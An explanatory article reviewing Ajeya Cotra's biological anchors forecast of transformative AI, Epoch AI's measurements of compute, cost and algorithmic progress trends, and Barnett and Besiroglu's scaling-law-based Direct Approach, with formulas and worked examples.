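# Epoch AI's follow-up work on Cotra's biological anchors forecast

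## Cotra's forecast and Epoch's 2022 explanation of it

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose wide use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when it might arrive. She estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it might take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could pay for them. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as a reference point. Her "biological anchors" are estimates of this training compute that start from a quantity in biology, such as the number of operations the brain performs per second.

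Cotra's draft is more than 200 pages long. In May 2022, Anson Ho wrote a shorter, visual explanation of it for Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch has since measured the trends behind the forecast and proposed a way to estimate the required compute without using biological comparisons.

Ho gives several reasons for focusing on compute. Researchers proposed many of the successful deep learning methods decades before there was enough hardware to make them competitive. Training compute had grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while algorithms had become about 44 times more efficient since 2012. Compute also has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms.

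### Two questions and six anchors

Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and how likely it is that a project could afford that much in a given year. She could extrapolate existing trends to answer the second. The first is harder because "the compute that trained the human brain" could cover one childhood or the whole history of animals with neurons. She therefore used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that the true requirement is roughly what that anchor implies.

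| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized compute, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
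| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All operations in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than every anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The medians are Cotra's, and the weights are as Ho reports them. In the text of her July 2020 draft, Cotra gives the short horizon anchor 20% and the long horizon anchor 15%, the reverse of Ho's figures. The neural network anchors total 65% in both versions.

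Cotra counted operations directly for the lifetime and evolution anchors. Her central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For the lifetime anchor, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds from birth to age 32, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. She raised this figure a thousandfold because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and because human-made artefacts tend to take more resources to produce than their natural counterparts. Even 10²⁷ FLOP looked too low to her, because if that were enough, some well-funded company would probably have trained a transformative model already. She therefore discounted the low end of the range, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

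Cotra estimated the computation done by evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by a standing population of 10²¹ animals, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, running at 10⁴ FLOP per second. She assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to the possibility that even this is too low, in which case her calculation has no TAI before 2100.

### The neural network anchors

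Most of the weight sits on the neural network anchors. Here Cotra imagined a model that runs on about as much compute as the brain and asked what its training would cost. Her formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the number of FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the architectures of 2020 were somewhat less refined than nature's. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per training sample. The term in brackets is the number of samples, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

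To estimate P, Cotra started from networks of the time, which performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass. A model working at human speed would make between 0.1 and 10 passes a second, so one running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

The number of samples comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's loss (how badly it predicts) from its size and its amount of training data. Cotra's reading of the evidence gave an exponent α of about 0.8 and a constant K of about 1,700, so that a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many samples. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters this comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every subjective second of horizon:

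| Effective horizon length | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 subjective second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1,000 subjective seconds (17 minutes) | 6.5 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 1,000,000 subjective seconds (12 days) | 6.5 × 10³⁶ FLOP |

Compute is proportional to the horizon, because nothing else in the formula changes with it. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Even the compute in the first row is more than two million times that amount.

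This arithmetic uses only the central values, whereas Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions and got lower medians. At 32 subjective seconds, the middle of the short range, the central values give 2 × 10³² FLOP, while her median is about 10³¹. Ho puts her median at 10³².

The exponent α was also open to revision, because new scaling results in 2022 suggested that samples should grow in proportion to parameters, which means an α of about 1. Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), calculated that, to first order, if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. This tenfold increase is one order of magnitude, while the plausible values of H span nine orders of magnitude.

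### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is how much data, in subjective seconds, a model must process per training sample before it gets feedback on its output. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, because the training program compares each guess with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. If a model writes a novel and an editor grades only the finished book, the model may work through months of subjective time for a single grade, and every second of that time uses compute. The long horizon anchor requires so much compute because training takes hundreds of trillions of these long samples.

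Cotra divided the possible values into three ranges: 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (short), 1,000 to 1 million (medium) and 1 million to 1 billion, or about 32 years (long). Within each range, she treated every factor of ten as equally likely, so the midpoints are about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. She set the upper limit above the time an early human needed to grow up and have children.

That limit reflects her main argument for long horizons. She thought a single model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does to transform the economy. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, is far less efficient. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar had 400,000 subjective years of play. The algorithm's efficiency had not improved dramatically over decades of use, so Cotra guessed that researchers would have to train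 a model to develop its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have done this with animals, and its feedback came about once a generation, after months or years.

She also listed ways around the problem. Human approval can stand in for distant outcomes, as when a small child brushes their teeth for a parent's approval. Long tasks may also break up into short ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), her colleague Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has learned to write a good next sentence and could then produce a whole essay one sentence at a time, without ever training on the longer task.

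Another possibility is that the part of a skill with slow feedback is simple to learn. In a toy example from Cotra, an agent must learn to control a complicated body, with feedback after one timestep, and to walk left rather than right, with feedback after 10,000. If the first takes N samples and the second takes M, the effective horizon is (N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M). Controlling the body is much harder to learn, so N is much larger than M and the average may be far closer to 1 than to 10,000. She saw a hint of this in OpenAI's Dota bot, which played 20-minute games well with a horizon of about two minutes.

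Real tasks mix skills with different horizon lengths, and Cotra had no settled view of how to combine them into one effective horizon. In one simple model, she gave a fraction q of the samples to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. The compute requirements for these two cases differ by a factor of roughly 150,000, and there was no measurement to determine which value of q was more accurate.

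Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She also thought differing intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought her treatment too conservative.

### What a project could afford

To get from compute to dates, Cotra made assumptions about three trends. She applied them from 2025 onward because she expected training runs to grow unusually fast before then.

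- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She took the ceiling from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

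Cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase the physical compute available for a training run, while algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A run with ten times the FLOP, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has twenty times the effective compute.

Cotra based her assumption about algorithms mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. They found that the newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, to match its performance, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, arguing that researchers can tune their methods directly to a well-defined benchmark but not to a transformative model that nobody has built.

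Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component, in a passage Scott Alexander reprints in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She had not given prices and spending much more attention. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, most of her effort went into the compute requirement. This priority made sense while estimates of that requirement ranged over more than twenty orders of magnitude. But an error in a yearly growth rate compounds, and Epoch later measured much faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed.

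### The result, and Ho's diagrams

For each year, Cotra lowered the compute requirement to allow for algorithmic progress, then calculated how much of the probability fell within the amount of compute the largest budget could buy. Ho reports the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She has since moved her own estimate earlier. She expected the model to overstate the chances in the first years, when regulation or missing datasets could delay a project that had enough compute, and to understate them in later decades, since researchers would probably have found other routes to TAI by then.

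Ho's own contribution was a set of diagrams showing how the parts of the forecast depend on each other. An overview diagram has the compute requirement on the left and affordability on the right, and further diagrams cover the anchors one at a time. Green boxes are inputs, red boxes are assumptions or limitations, and blue boxes are everything else. Many boxes link to the relevant passage of Cotra's report, so readers can check her argument for an assumption. The diagrams don't calculate the forecast, so readers who want to see how different horizon weights change the date need the spreadsheet and notebook that Cotra published with the report.

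Ho also urged caution about the affordability side of the model. OpenAI's influential analysis *AI and Compute* had estimated how fast the compute used in large training runs was growing. Epoch had recently found this estimate too high, and found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the analysis. Cotra's forecast extends similar trends for decades, and Ho considered the main uncertainty about affordability to be whether they would continue beyond the next several years.

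### What an analogy with the brain can establish

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and estimates of its operations per second give a rough size for one system that has it. But gradient descent might not produce anything comparable in a network of that size. To estimate how much training such a network would need, Cotra had to rely on scaling laws from much smaller models and on her guesses about horizon length.

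Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece, a series of imagined dialogues, opens with Hans Moravec, the roboticist who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computation in different ways. He expected Cotra's figures to be wildly inapplicable to whatever method first produces human-level AI, and thought some of her parameters might not even correspond to anything in its design. He also didn't accept her figure as a ceiling, because it would be one only if the method could work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

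In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky answered that the method bounds timelines without pinpointing them. He granted that TAI will almost certainly not come out of one giant run of blind trial and error, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. But on Cotra's projections, a project in 2060 could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had forty years to work on everything else. He would be at least mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then. He gave TAI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2060, he found it hard to see how anyone could go below 25% or above 75%.

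Karnofsky and Yudkowsky differ most sharply on whether the compute-heavy route would work. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls something not too far from the GPT architecture a strong contender for producing TAI, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. If he is right, finding a method that needs less compute can only bring the date forward, and it does not matter that nobody can yet describe that method. Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3 has turned out to be wrong. Models have gone far beyond GPT-3, and Alexander, looking back in 2026, found that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning.

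An upper bound on TAI's arrival date does not show how much sooner TAI could come. Yudkowsky expected it earlier than Cotra did, and Karnofsky concedes that her report gives someone who expects short timelines on other grounds no reason to change their mind.

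## Measured trends in compute, cost and algorithms

The date when Cotra's bound takes effect depends on growth rates she had spent little time on. Epoch's researchers measured those rates from records of past AI systems and chips, beginning with the physical inputs. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) tracked the compute used in training. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) tracked how much computing power a dollar buys. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, Ben Cottier (2023) tracked the cost of training runs. The table compares their results with the November 2026 figures on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard.

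| Trend | First estimate | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 4× a year (2010–2022) | 5× a year since 2020 |
| Cost of a training run | about 3× a year (2009–2022) | 3.5× a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | about 1.3× a year (2006–2021) | 1.49× a year since 2023 |

The two columns cover different systems and chips. The early studies included many kinds of machine learning systems and graphics chips. The newer compute figure covers only the largest language models, and the newer chip figure measures the performance per dollar of the AI chips that customers bought.

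Most of the growth in compute comes from larger budgets. If the cost of a run grows 3.5 times a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49 times, compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the measured 5. Cotra's estimate of 1.3 times a year for hardware improvement was roughly right, but she assumed that the largest budget would grow only 1.4 times a year from 2025.

Epoch AI expects the trends to hold until 2030, though some of their components may not. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the yearly figure averages over one large jump. Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs. A developer gains little from a run of more than about nine months, because a run started later with better chips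 and algorithms could overtake it. On the current trend, developers will reach that length around 2027.

### Inferring algorithmic progress from past models

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. Cotra had relied on Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet, but Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI showed that its result depends on the chosen target accuracy. If the target is low, an early design can reach it with a little more compute, so later designs look only slightly better. If the target is high, the early design may need almost unlimited compute, and nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. The estimated rate of progress can differ by a factor of about ten between a low and a high target.

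Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results instead, and Epoch later applied the same approach to language models. For language models it works as follows:

1. Collect models with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on a common test.
2. Take a scaling law, which predicts loss from size and data.
3. Add time to it, by assuming that each parameter and each piece of data becomes more useful at a constant rate every year.
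4. Find the rates that best match the collected models, and convert them into a halving time.

With the time terms, the scaling law is:

Loss = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the number of years since a base year. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. g and h are the rates at which better algorithms make parameters and data more effective. The fit also determines A, B, α and β. After t years, a developer can reach the same loss with a model e^(gt) times smaller, trained on e^(ht) times less data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two reductions multiply, and the compute needed halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. If g + h is 1.04 a year, it halves every eight months.

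For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu used about 100 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They found that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given performance every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. About 45% of the improvement in performance came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data.

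Epoch AI's best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a fall by a factor of nearly three each year. Cotra had assumed a halving every two to three years.

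Ho and colleagues credited 60–95% of the gains in performance to more compute and data, and only 5–40% to algorithms. Algorithms improved quickly, but compute grew even faster, especially after about 2018. They estimated that the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was worth almost two years of ordinary progress. They also warned that the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because the two improved together over the whole period. Dozens of alternative versions of the statistical model gave a wide range of rates of algorithmic progress.

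### Differences between labs

The formula assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this can bias the estimate of progress in either direction, because labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If the labs with the best algorithms also train on the most data, some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to data, and the estimate is too low. But a lab with better algorithms may be able to beat its rivals with less data, in which case the estimate is too high.

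Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. True progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

To estimate the error, Whitfill compared values of β, which describes how strongly extra data lowers the loss. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Because the yearly rate is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If progress were nine times slower, a gain of 3 times a year would become about 1.13 times. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale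 of the models in their dataset.

In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepted that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. But a rate as low as 1.13 times a year is hard to reconcile with comparisons of individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this kind of improvement implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

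### Differences between scales

Another assumption in the formula is that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They trained small models with and without the main algorithmic innovations of 2012 to 2023 and could account for an efficiency gain of less than 10 times. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. They therefore put the total gain at small scale below 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the 2024 estimate for the same period.

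They next trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Ho. In the 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and later refinements to the Transformer seemed to give about the same gain at every scale.

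Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain by extrapolating these results and adding published estimates. Innovations that help more as compute grows contributed a factor of about 2,900, or close to 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.4. Most of the scale-dependent gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from the 2022 "Chinchilla" results, which led developers to train on more data for a given model size.

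The largest gains are extrapolations to models trained with about 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the experiments, none of which used more than 10¹⁸. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. Ho gives the result considerable weight but points out that scale dependence could itself change at larger scales, and would like the experiments repeated with more compute.

GPT-2 gives a rough check on progress at a low, fixed level of capability. It cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of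 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Byrnes offers the split as a plausible guess, but it fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that progress has been much slower for small models.

### Better data and cheaper copies

Estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be higher when they are based on benchmark scores rather than loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves the score. The remaining improvement among leading models implied that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. This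 estimate depends heavily on the generation used, ranging from a factor of 4 with LLaMA 2 to 20 with LLaMA 3.1. The researchers also had too little data to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale, so they assumed it doesn't.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found a still faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured how fast the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each level, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and 60-fold in a weighted average. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Each line is based on only a few models, and Ho notes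 that the method sometimes gives absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

Matching an existing model is also easier than being the first to reach its capabilities, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The first developer to train a transformative model would have no larger transformative model to distill, so using Scher's rate in Cotra's forecast would make the forecast too early.

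Ho's best guess, in the February 2026 post, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This covers all of training, including the later stage when developers train a model that can already predict text to reason and follow instructions. Ho doubted that new algorithms could explain such a rate. At 10 times a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho therefore attributed much of the progress to better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to synthetic text, which other models write for training. Ho thought scale dependence mattered as well, but wasn't sure that the two together were enough to explain the measured rates.

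Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two to separate their effects. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. Patel and Han also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't show.

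### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

Researchers outside the leading labs rarely see how well the newest models predict text before later stages of training change them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published these measurements for the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use such measurements to compare their progress and agree on shared safety standards.

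The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The acceleration is surprising because, under a scaling law, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute, so the decline would have slowed if compute had grown at a steady rate and nothing else had changed.

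It doesn't follow that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the decline came from better algorithms and data and how much came from larger training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. If so, part of the steep decline would be a one-time recovery.

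The long flat stretch before the 2026 break fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI also tested the models on a small amount of code, and it changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. That change might have distorted the slow early trend, but it can't have caused the 2026 break.

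GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

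### Multiplying compute by an algorithmic factor

Forecasts such as Cotra's estimate future physical compute and algorithmic efficiency separately, then combine them. This works if a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the factor grows with scale, some of the measured algorithmic progress is a result of larger training runs.

In the LSTM experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute made it about 2.6 times larger. If that pattern continued while training compute grew fivefold each year, the advantage would almost double every year without any new algorithms, and the 2024 method would count this as algorithmic progress.

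A forecaster who then applied the measured rate to Cotra's compute requirement would count some of the gain twice. Her requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, when language models already used Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs does not lower it. Later innovations, including the Chinchilla results and better data, can lower it.

Scale dependence also means that projections of compute and algorithmic progress must vary together. If budgets stop growing, gains from scale-dependent algorithms slow down as well, so changing only a model's compute projection makes its TAI forecast too early. Small experiments can cause the opposite error by understating how much compute an algorithm saves at larger scales. In a hypothetical example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2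 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The size of this distortion depends on the period an estimate covers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects it to be small when a company compares its algorithms with those of the year before. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its algorithms from a year earlier would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, a gain of about 3.3 times. Comparing both sets of algorithms at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP gives a gain of 2.5 times. Compute only tripled between the two models, whereas it grew by many orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023. Companies could make this comparison with their own records, and Davidson urges them to publish the results.

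## The Direct Approach: estimating the compute needed from scaling laws

Epoch's trend studies measure how fast effective compute grows, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how much would be enough for TAI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to estimate this without biological anchors. They objected that Cotra's model has many free variables and spreads its estimate of the compute required over more than 20 orders of magnitude. Models of this type also tend to forecast only human-level AI, so they can't be checked against the weaker systems that already exist.

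Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from the loss of language models. Developers train these models to imitate human text, and scaling laws predict how close the imitation gets as compute grows. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from that of skilled people, the model is at least as competent as those people. For example, a model that writes long, original programs that are just like those on GitHub, and just as likely to run, has in some functional sense learned to program.

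A model can match human performance without imitating humans. A Go program, for example, can play very well in a style that no human would use. Developers may therefore find a way to reach human-level performance that takes less compute than imitation, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level performance.

Barnett and Besiroglu measure imitation by k-performance, the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a judge must read to tell a model's output from a human expert's. In their chess example, which counts moves instead of tokens, a program has a k-performance of 250 if a grandmaster needs an average of 250 moves to recognise it. Almost all games end before then, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

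### From loss to k-performance

The derivation uses a scaling law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted the same formula that Epoch used to measure algorithmic progress, without the time terms:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow, the loss L approaches E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model.

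In information theory, cross-entropy loss is the sum of two parts: the entropy of the text and the divergence between the text and the model. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writing. If E is the entropy, then L − E is the divergence. It is also the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge about who wrote it. The number of tokens the judge needs follows from this:

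1. The judge starts with even odds that the text is human or artificial, and knows how likely each source is to produce any given token.
2. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. On a logarithmic scale this is addition, and the average token of human text adds L − E in favour of a human author.
3. The judge stops at 90% confidence in either answer. This means odds of nine to one, or ln 9 ≈ 2.20 on the logarithmic scale.
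4. The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average evidence for the correct answer at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. At L − E per token, collecting it takes 1.76 / (L − E) tokens.

People are worse at this than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore introduce a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs. A human might update too cautiously on every clue, or might notice only some of the clues. Both versions give the same average:

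k ≈ 1.76 × slowdown factor / (L − E)

The steps above treat tokens as independent, although each word depends on the words before it. To extend the argument to real text, Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics don't change over time and can be learned from a single long sample. They grant that natural language doesn't fit this model, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, but they consider the model a useful approximation.

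### A worked example

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above E. An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to recognise its output. A human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 380 tokens, or roughly 280 words.

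The value of 53 is the median in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool built on the method. The 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290. The tool's 80% interval for the k-performance that TAI requires is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. Epoch's staff supplied both distributions in internal polls. Their starting point for k was the length of a scientific paper, which they estimated at about 5,600 tokens on average. They chose it because they thought a model that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative.

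For a k-performance of 21,000 with a slowdown factor of 53, the loss has to come within 0.0044 of E. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, and the combination that minimizes it is roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters (N) and 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens (D). This takes about 10³⁵ FLOP and more than three million times Chinchilla's training data. If k were 5,600, the length of one paper, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be enough.

These figures depend heavily on the constants in the scaling law, and the published constants were flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 245 of DeepMind's training runs from a chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead researchers confirmed, and rounding β from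 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The original formula also recommended about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refitted formula agrees with the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

The table repeats the example with both sets of constants and a slowdown factor of 53.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's loss above E | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chinchilla's k-performance | about 380 tokens | about 600 tokens |
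| Compute for a k-performance of 21,000 | about 10³⁵ FLOP | about 3 × 10³² FLOP |
| Increase in compute for ten times the k-performance | 3 million times | 400,000 times |

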